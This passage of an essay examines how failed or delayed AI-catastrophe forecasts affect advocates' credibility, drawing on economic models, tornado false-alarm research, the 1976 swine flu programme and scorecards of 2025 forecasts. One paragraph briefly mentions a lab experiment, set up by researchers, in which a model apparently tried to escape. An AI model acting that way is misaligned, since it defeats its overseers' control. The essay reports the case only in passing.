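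Several readers thought he had misjudged how people would react. Even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, they said, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that nobody would laugh at the people who had called it important. Another reader expected impressive AI to make the advocates look worse, because people would enjoy its benefits, see no catastrophe, and conclude that the doomers had tried to stop something wonderful.

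By December 2026, AI systems were settling problems that had been open for years, so the first group had been right about AI's abilities. But the other reader's point was about harm, and a public impressed by AI may still come to think it is harmless. Ó hÉigeartaigh's year, 2028, has not arrived either.

The charge of crying wolf was common well before then. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, said at a conference in late 2024 that there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer on AI safety, checked the articles and posts that made the accusation and found that none cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had failed. She then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that met her standard. Some accusations were premature. Geoffrey Hinton, the pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than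 people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that prediction wrong before 2043.

She admits that her search was limited. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and many already agreed with her. Instead of failed predictions, she found proposals for strict rules on models that later proved harmless. In 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit, suggested that models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. That is a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047, and Meta had already released a larger model for anyone to download.

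Hastings-Woodhouse is right that asking for a rule is different from predicting a disaster without it. But a person who wants burdensome rules for a class of models must think the danger serious enough to justify the burden. If that whole class turns out to be harmless, listeners have some reason to trust that person's next threshold less. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this particular threshold a mistake. She also says that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that her own movement cried wolf.

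Gary Marcus thinks the damage is already under way. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that talk of imminent human-level AI has drawn attention away from harms such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography. He fears that people will ignore the warnings when such AI does arrive. Marcus has long argued that AI companies oversell their systems, so he also has a stake in the outcome of this argument.

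Publicly revising a forecast can also damage a forecaster's credibility. Wiblin (2026) describes how predicted timelines to transformative AI became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of the year to later dates than before. Forecasters are doing their job when they revise in response to new evidence, but someone who remembers only the first date will think they missed a deadline and set another.

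A forecaster with a good record can stay credible after a revision like that. Kokotajlo still has an audience after pushing back the dates in *AI 2027*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* credits this partly to a 2021 blog post in which he correctly anticipated the chatbot boom. In the example of the 90% forecaster, the listener is 82% sure that she is sound after one success followed by one miss, compared with 9% after a miss alone.

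The clearest example of credibility gained comes from a former critic. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) recalls attending an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015. He was alarmed that a movement that could help the world's poorest people was so focused on a technology that did not exist, and he wrote an article saying so. He now calls this an obvious error and says he trusts "this specific community of people" much more. He points to two forecasters from that community, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for AI in 2025 were very accurate. Their main mistake was underestimating AI companies' revenue.

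Matthews now works for a foundation that funds AI safety, so his change of mind isn't typical of the public's. He credits the community with foreseeing that AI would improve quickly and become hugely important. Whether AI will escape human control is a separate prediction, and nobody has yet seen it come true or fail. One reader of his essay, who had also once dismissed AI, accepted that the community had been right about AI's progress but called its effect on the risk "a different debate". Another reader had seen no strong evidence that the community's work had reduced the risk.

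### The case for speaking plainly

Ó hÉigeartaigh advised stressing uncertainty. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks advocates lose more by holding back. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that when a speaker is embarrassed by her own opinion, listeners notice and treat it as embarrassing. It also argues that they can tell when a proposal doesn't match the belief behind it. The people who drafted SB 1047 feared catastrophe, but by Soares's account the bill mostly required annual safety reports. He thinks this made politicians suspect its real purpose was to protect big companies from competition.

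One person who helped draft SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been milder. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

Soares puts more weight on how people responded to the book, which is as blunt as its title. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reports that few of the celebrities they wrote to without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly.

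These replies show that blunt claims can get a respectful first hearing, at least from people who agree to read a book. They came too early to show what happens to a blunt speaker's credibility if years pass without the predicted events. The members of Congress who kept their praise private evidently thought that agreeing in public was still risky.

One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argued that people have learned to ignore all warnings about terrible but unlikely events, because they hear too many to evaluate each one. Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied AI thinks the danger is tiny, and that advocates who call it tiny to sound moderate do harm. Another commenter agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but warned against presenting a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners feel that the speaker takes them for idiots.

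Plain speech is easy to confuse with confident prediction. "There is a one in five chance that this kills us, and we should stop" is as blunt as anything in Soares's essay, and in the worked example a speaker who gives a warning at those odds loses five points if nothing happens. One of Soares's examples of courage, telling a listener that AI is their most likely cause of death, is a much stronger claim. Because it has no date, no single year can refute it, but the speaker will also gain little if it proves right.

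### When fear for a reputation hides the truth

An adviser who is anxious to keep her credibility may say too little. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an honest adviser who misleads someone who shares all her aims, only because she wants him to believe her later.

Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is bad policy. If she says so, the policymaker may take her for a racist and discount her advice on everything else. The model applies equally well to AI. Suppose an official must decide how strictly to regulate a new system that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. His adviser has evidence that is right 75% of the time. He thinks she is equally likely to be unbiased and share his goals or to be biased and always want the strictest possible rule. He regulates more strictly when he thinks danger is more likely. He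 then learns whether the system is dangerous and revises his opinion of her before they face a second decision of the same kind.

Morris solves the model backwards, starting with the second decision. By then the adviser no longer needs to protect her reputation, so she tells the truth if she is unbiased and says "dangerous" whatever the evidence if she is biased. An official who gives even odds that she is unbiased will, on hearing "dangerous", put the chance of danger at 58%. If he is 90% sure that she is unbiased, he will put it at 70%. An unbiased adviser with accurate information therefore has good reason to want his trust.

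Now take the first decision, and suppose that an unbiased adviser tells the truth there too. A biased adviser who cares equally about both decisions will say "dangerous" both times. The official knows this, and his opinion of the adviser changes as follows:

| What she says | How the system turns out | Belief that she is unbiased (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Safe or dangerous | 100% |
| "Dangerous" | Dangerous | 43% |
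| "Dangerous" | Safe | 20% |

An adviser loses trust with the person she advises when she warns him, even if she is right. Biased advisers give the same warning every time, so whenever the danger is real, he would expect a correct warning from one of them.

An unbiased adviser whose evidence points to danger therefore has to choose between improving the first decision and being trusted more on the second. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that she stays honest until the second decision matters about twelve times as much to her as the first. Beyond that point, she has a reason to say "safe" despite her evidence. If the second decision matters even more, the official learns nothing from the first conversation, because he knows that even unbiased advisers are reassuring him to keep his trust.

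Morris points out that advice is certain to break down only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the damage. This is less reassuring for AI, because an adviser who expects the crucial decisions to come in 2030 may keep quiet in 2026 to save her influence. If her timelines are wrong, the crucial decisions may have been the ones made in 2026. The model also applies in the other direction. If the official suspects his adviser of wanting to please AI companies, he will trust her less if she says AI is safe, so she has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

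Officials may still have reason to consider reputations. In the model, a biased adviser sometimes tells the truth to look unbiased, and the official learns something about whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

The result depends on the official being unable to check what the adviser saw. If the adviser can prove afterwards what she saw, concern for her reputation can keep her honest. An adviser who can show a test in which a model helped to design a weapon is in a much better position than one who can offer only a judgement that future models will be hard to control. The result also depends on the suspected bias running in one known direction. When an official thinks that advisers may be biased either way, they can still be honest in the simple version of Morris's model, where they choose between two messages. If they can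 give finer-grained answers, Morris expects those answers to cluster towards the middle.

Concern for reputation does not always make experts more cautious. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, show that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an offensive position for the sake of their reputations.

In *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), an expert distorts her advice because she wants to look well informed, whereas Morris's adviser does so to look unbiased. Suppose that everyone puts the chance of an AI disaster next year at 5%, and an expert receives evidence of danger that is right 80% of the time. The chance rises to 17%, which is a good reason for precautions. But if she can say only "disaster" or "no disaster", and people will judge her by whether she was right, she does better to say "no disaster", because that is still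 83% likely. In the simplest version of the model, an expert with evidence this good reports it honestly only if the initial chance was between 20% and 80%.

Letting an expert state a probability doesn't fully solve the problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, found that even when experts can say anything, listeners can believe which way the evidence points but not how strongly. So if the villagers in the parable think the boy cares mainly about looking well informed, they may reasonably hear "5% chance of a wolf" as just "wolf". The 2006 paper adds that experts who know their own ability may instead exaggerate when listeners expect their overall opinion and not just their latest evidence.

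### When one speaker's failure costs everyone

Morris's adviser risks only her own reputation. Advocates and company executives also share a reputation with people they do not control, as effective altruists found when FTX collapsed.

Sharing a reputation changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a researcher is considering a bold public forecast with a 30% chance of coming true. If it comes true, her standing rises by 10 points. If it fails, the field loses 20 points in total, but her share of that loss is only 2 points.

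Her expected result: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = +1.6

The field's expected result, including hers: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11

If a forecaster makes a prediction that her colleagues would rather she didn't make, and it fails, they share the loss of credibility. An investor who bets with borrowed money also leaves part of any loss to others, but lenders can charge interest for that risk, which her colleagues can't do.

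Speakers take more risk than their field would choose only when blame spreads further than credit. If a correct forecast also raised her colleagues' standing by 40 points, the field would expect to gain 1 point and would want her to go ahead. Credit spread this way in Matthews's essay, where a few people's accurate predictions led him to trust a whole community, including members who had predicted nothing.

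It can be reasonable to blame a whole field for a failed prediction. If ten advocates relied on the same argument to forecast a disaster by 2028, and the forecast fails, that is evidence against all of them. By the same reasoning, their agreement beforehand should have counted as one opinion, not ten. Listeners are wrong to blame people who used a different argument or disagreed publicly.

Groups act as if they expect outsiders to make that mistake. After a violent attack in 2026, reports said the suspect had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the group said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence. This shows that PauseAI thought its reputation was at risk, but not how many people blamed it.

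A field also has few ways to restrain its members. In early 2025 an AI safety researcher complained that a popular anonymous account had sensationalised one of his team's experiments by making it sound as if a model had tried to escape in the wild, when the team had set up the situation to see what the model would do. Other readers checked the post and found it didn't say this had happened in the wild, and some thought it a fair summary. The researcher could publish a correction and ask the account to stop, but he couldn't force it to.

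## What happens to people whose warnings fail: the evidence

If audiences followed Bayes' rule, a few years without the predicted event would cost a cautious forecaster little trust and a confident one much more. Real audiences may not react this way. Researchers have studied their reactions mostly with weather warnings, which often fail and whose failures a public agency records. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

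### Tornado warnings

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the US with different false-alarm ratios, to see whether false alarms lead to more deaths. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, otherwise similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect was about as large as that of how early the warning came. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

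Deaths are harder to misreport than opinions, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe what anyone did on hearing a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done, completing 804 telephone interviews with households within a month of 17 tornadoes and false alarms between 2008 and 2010. Their results imply that where a county's recent false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

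In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. They surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve southeastern U.S. states in the summer of 2016. Where a county's false alarm ratio was ten points higher, people's odds of acting were 3% to 6% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two results. They may differ because Trainor's team asked about a particular storm a few weeks earlier, while Lim's participants had to think back to a past tornado. False alarms may also have been so common in Lim's region that one more made little difference. The average county ratio there was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. Trainor's survey is weakened by its 11% response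 rate, and the team urges caution. But the two studies that found an effect measured behaviour better, so false alarms probably do make people somewhat less likely to act.

People don't seem to know how often warnings fail. In Trainor's survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. Lim's participants guessed 39%. In both surveys, people's impressions of the false alarm rate were weakly related or unrelated to the real one. So if false alarms change behaviour, they do so without people accurately tracking how often they happen. People may get out of the habit of going to the basement. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as having weaker tornadoes that are safer to ignore.

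People also disagree about whether a false alarm is anybody's fault. When Trainor's team asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it. One person said "they lied to us". Lim's participants were more forgiving. Relief and gratitude rose most after a false alarm, and anger hardly changed. Some 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. But they were predicting their own behavior, and people may overestimate their patience.

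### How far tornadoes resemble AI

A warning of an AI catastrophe is harder to sustain than a tornado warning for at least two reasons. About one tornado warning in four comes true, which reminds people why they should listen. Warnings of an AI takeover can't maintain trust this way, because a takeover wouldn't be a regular event. Heeding a tornado warning also takes only half an hour in a basement, while a law on AI is a far greater burden, so legislators have reason to require a higher probability that the warning is right before they act.

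AI advocates have it easier in other ways. A family in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year and learn to ignore them, whereas most legislators have heard few AI forecasts with a date attached. People also find out within the hour if a tornado warning was wrong, while few check what a campaigner said about 2025.

Because of these differences, nobody should apply the 12% to 29% figure to AI. But the tornado studies suggest that opinion polls could miss some of the damage from failed warnings, because people may respond less to later warnings without thinking worse of whoever issued them.

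### Probabilities against flat warnings

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that varies between counties. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), University of Washington students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. Leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

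Most students received advice from a computer, which recommended salt once the chance of a freeze passed a threshold. LeClerc varied the threshold between groups. The costs below are what a student would have paid by always following the advice.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights advised | False alarms | Freezes missed | Total cost | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
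| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as warnings became rarer, even though the advice got worse. The students gave their highest ratings to an adviser that missed 11 of the 18 freezes. The differences in trust are small, but they should worry anyone who wants to protect her credibility by speaking only when she is sure. Her audience may trust her more even as she fails to warn them of most of what happens.

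Stating the probability worked better than warning less often. Among students whose computer used the 20% threshold, those who saw only the advice made choices with an expected cost of $1,050 a night. Those who also saw the probability of a freeze followed the advice more often and reduced this to $991. The lowest possible expected cost was $920, so adding the probability removed almost half of the avoidable cost. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without giving probabilities had no reliable effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

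LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) stressed in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions. But the highest and lowest rates in their experiment were fairly close together, at 68% and 53%. The experiment can't show how people treat an adviser whose warnings have all been false so far, which is the position of anyone who has warned only of an AI catastrophe.

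### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Campaigners may fear that "one in five" sounds weak. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested a related concern, that admitting uncertainty lowers trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, some participants read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read only that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

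Across the four online experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and made almost no difference to trust in the people who produced it. The vague statement reduced trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for its source. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The pattern also held for immigration, where people's existing opinions affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

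Unemployment figures describe the present, and people might react differently to uncertainty about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) first found broadly similar results for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in twelve countries. They then showed some of 2,309 British participants a forecast of 591 deaths a day in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not reduce trust in the forecast or in the forecasters.

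Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment with a different result, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, in which Americans who saw predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally. Kreps and Kriner also found that playing down uncertainty could raise support for a projection at first, but that a later reversal could cancel the gain or even lower trust in science.

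When experts disagree, as they do about AI, calling for precautions may increase trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian study in which participants read about a disputed health risk from a made-up microbe in tap water. They trusted the government slightly more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

On this evidence, an adviser loses little trust by saying "20%" and may lose more by saying only that things are uncertain. But nearly all these experiments measured trust minutes after people read a message, before anyone could know whether a forecast had failed. The ranges were also narrower than those for AI, where an honest forecaster may have to say that transformative systems could arrive in two years or in twenty.

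### How experts explain their own failures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

For some forecasts, Tetlock asked the experts to estimate in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Those two estimates determine how much the experts should change their minds afterwards, as they did for the legislator judging his adviser. When the forecasts failed, the experts changed their minds much less than they should have, given their own estimates.

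Some experts whose forecasts had failed said that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that a shock nobody could have foreseen had prevented it. Others said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to overestimate a danger than to miss it. Some who had expected Canada to break up could point out that Quebec's 1995 independence referendum failed by about one percentage point. Any of these defences may be true in a given case, but they are suspicious because experts used them mainly when they had been wrong, and hardly ever said that a successful forecast had nearly failed.

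Their audiences were not much stricter. Tetlock found that the experts most sought after by the media tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. He suggests that journalists want a clear story and that few people look up old predictions. If so, Clark may worry too much about looking like Chicken Little to the general public. However, a campaign group that exists because of one prediction cannot move on from a mistake as easily as a pundit who comments on dozens of subjects.

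### The swine flu programme of 1976

The best-documented case of officials acting on a warning that failed began in February 1976, when a recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratory scientists identified a swine virus that they thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen soldiers were confirmed ill, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected around 200 more.

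David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating almost the whole country before winter. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on March 24 after meeting scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had each developed a polio vaccine. Congress provided $135 million.

Nobody gave Ford a probability. The experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, according to a later review by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg. Even the low figure justified preparing, because a 2% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means 2,000 expected deaths, and manufacturers needed months to make enough vaccine. But the government could have stockpiled the doses and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting them, as one of the CDC's advisers suggested in March and Sabin later came to favour.

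When vaccinations began on October 1, no outbreak had appeared beyond Fort Dix. Later that month, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections. The deaths were probably coincidental, but several states suspended their programmes. Then doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 in all. Hardly anyone would have objected to that risk in a severe pandemic.

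Joseph Califano, the incoming health secretary, dismissed Sencer in February 1977 and commissioned the review. Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a physician, published *The Swine Flu Affair* in 1978. They faulted the specialists for overconfidence in theories built on little evidence, and the government for deciding more in March than it had to, but they did not conclude that the danger had been imaginary. Nobody had specified what evidence would make officials reconsider, so the programme continued as months passed without a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg also thought officials had paid too little attention to the long-term credibility of their institutions.

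Sencer never accepted that the decision was wrong. Thirty years later, he and a former colleague wrote that when lives are at stake it is "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction".

Sencer lost his post over the episode, but wider damage to public health is harder to find. In 1977 the same department began a campaign to immunise children, and within a few years more than 90% of those starting school were vaccinated. Sencer went on to run New York City's health department. No one can say how much he was blamed for the pandemic that never came and how much for the injuries. His reputation might have suffered much less if the programme had only wasted $135 million. If so, people whose AI forecasts fail would be at greater risk when those forecasts had led to a burdensome law than when they had only been made in a speech.

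### GPT-5 and the claim that the doomers were wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after months of high expectations. Many users were disappointed, and some were angry that the company had withdrawn an older model they preferred. Two days later David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people who predicted a rapid take-off had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the best models were similar in capability. Soon afterwards his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction, "now effectively proven wrong".

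GPT-5 could not have refuted the best-known forecasts, because the dates they gave had not arrived. *AI 2027*, published that April, describes unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 and rapid self-improvement beginning in 2027. GPT-5 also did not clearly depart from the trend. The evaluation group METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April. Sacks had a stronger argument when he said that the leading models performed similarly, which was evidence against the expectation that one company would quickly pull away.

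So the advocates' reputations came under attack even though none of their predictions had failed. It is less clear that the attack changed policy. Sacks had backed a proposed ban on state AI laws in June, and in July the administration told Nvidia it could resume selling H20 chips to China. The disappointment over GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for positions they already held.

### Scoring the forecasts of 2025

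*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it contains many numerical predictions. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, scored it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI systems outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028.

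The AI Futures Project says that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, and that it had not yet seen METR's experiment when it made the estimate. In that experiment, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI tools.

Not all the authors had expected the scenario's dates. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, says it predicted that superhuman programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought. Kokotajlo's median forecast at publication was 2028, a year after the scenario's date.

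He later revised his forecast in both directions. By the end of 2025 he had moved his median for an "automated coder" to late 2029. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) brought his median forward to mid-2028, citing results from newer models and a higher estimate of how quickly AI was becoming able to handle longer tasks. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

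In response to prominent news coverage of the delay in these forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct what they saw as misunderstandings. They said their estimates had shifted gradually, not in one dramatic retreat. To reduce confusion, they also changed which author's assumptions their online model displays by default. A group that publishes a vivid scenario alongside several people's probabilities can expect the public to remember the scenario better than the probabilities.

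Anthropic's forecast is more demanding in some respects. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, can use any digital interface a human worker uses, and can work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. They could also control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

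By December 2026, AI had exceeded the first condition in mathematics by settling problems that had defeated leading mathematicians for decades. Models also often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evidence is thinner for biology and for running a laboratory, and AI still does badly on tasks that need quick reactions, so it cannot yet use every interface as a person can. Anthropic has a few months left. If nothing changed in that time, it would be fair to say that Anthropic was right about the level of reasoning but expected that breadth too soon.

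Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) reviewed eight of his main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade away. The scorecard also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, to guard against the excuses Tetlock collected.

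| Forecast | When due | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, pace of progress in 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman programmers | March 2027 | Not yet due, and its lead author expects it later |
| Anthropic, powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Met in mathematics, not shown across most fields |
| Aschenbrenner, human-level AI | 2027 | Not yet due |
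| Aschenbrenner, decline of open models | Already testable | Wrong |
| Krishnan, imminent human-level AI "proven wrong" | August 2025 | Premature |

*AI 2027* depends most on the idea that AI will speed up AI research, and recent evidence favours that idea. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The scenario predicted too much progress for 2025, but it may have been right about why progress would accelerate. Its predictions of an AI takeover remain untested.

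### Did the advocates lose influence?

After GPT-5's release, supporters of AI regulation kept winning in some states and the White House kept opposing them, much as before. This suggests that the reaction to GPT-5 did not seriously weaken people who warned about advanced AI, since that should have made legislation harder to pass. Before the release, on July 1, 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after GPT-5 appeared, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

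Public concern about AI rose well before most of the 2025 forecasts and then stayed high. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, and 50% in June 2025. The June 2025 survey was too early to capture the response to GPT-5, but the Blue Rose survey suggests that voters did not lose interest in 2026.

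Attention then surged in the autumn of 2026, even as shares tied to AI fell sharply. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, described the public attention that followed. Trump called such fears a "hoax" that month, according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported. But Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders the US opposed robust regulation of any kind.

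If the movement had lost its audience in 2025, it probably would not have received this much attention a year later. But attention is a poor measure of credibility. People may have listened to Coxon because he had given up a job at Anthropic, or because AI's achievements that year were hard to ignore, while having less trust than before in people who had forecast specific dates. Polls on concern about AI wouldn't show that loss of trust, because they don't measure whom people believe. The advocates might also have had more influence if none of their predicted dates had slipped.

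No study isolates the effect of failed AI predictions on a speaker's influence. A simple experiment could start to measure it. Researchers could describe a forecaster to several hundred legislative staff, tell half of them that the events she predicted for 2025 had not happened on time, and compare how much each group changed its mind when she issued a new warning. A third group could learn about the missed dates and the probabilities she originally gave. This would test whether giving probabilities, which helped LeClerc's students, also preserves the influence of a forecaster whose predicted dates were too early.

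## What allies cost: coalitions and party identity

A forecaster can work alone, but anyone who wants Congress to pass a law needs allies, and allies have their own aims. Coalition cost is what a group loses by working with them. The group may have to adopt positions it would not otherwise hold, or turn down a deal it would like because its allies would leave. People who dislike its allies may also stop listening to it.

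Unlike a political bet, buying shares usually doesn't require allies. Someone who buys Nvidia shares doesn't have to agree with the other owners about trade unions, and they can't stop her from selling or from buying shares in an oil company. But some investors do need other people's cooperation. For example, an activist who wants to replace a company's board has to win other shareholders' votes.

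### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law, the Great American AI Act. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. Roll Call (2026) reported that two more members from each party joined them in releasing it.

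The draft offered safety advocates a good deal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes its main provisions on catastrophic risk:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that works on AI testing, would receive $100 million a year and become a regulator.
- Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, partly in wording copied from California's SB 53.
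- Outside auditors, licensed by CAISI, would regularly check whether each developer's precautions were adequate.

State laws already cover some of this, but Bullock argues that the federal version would have more force because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules. Under SB 53, he says, Elon Musk's company xAI can comply with a cursory safety plan. An Illinois law requires audits but lets companies choose and pay their auditors, who will compete to cause the least trouble. Federal rules could set a minimum quality for safety plans, limit auditors' conflicts of interest and allow their licences to be revoked. But the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, and it protected whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of federal law.

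In return, the AI industry would get pre-emption. For three years, until about 2029, states could not enforce or pass laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its effect, so a state could not avoid pre-emption by presenting a rule about training as a rule about use. On that reading, the draft would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would almost certainly also override a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several laws that protect children from chatbots. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good.

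### Why safety groups opposed the draft

The campaign against Trahan began before the draft was public. After she announced that she was working on a pre-emption bill, a coalition started a petition asking her not to sponsor one. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* lists among the coalition's members the safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the consumer group Public Citizen, and a local branch of the progressive network Indivisible. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, is ARI's president.

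On June 1, three days before the text came out, ARI announced advertisements in Trahan's district. MacKenzie said in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* that the ads focus on risks to children and civil rights. The Massachusetts politics newsletter MASSterList describes one that plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a boy's suicide and a school shooting, then asks viewers to call Trahan.

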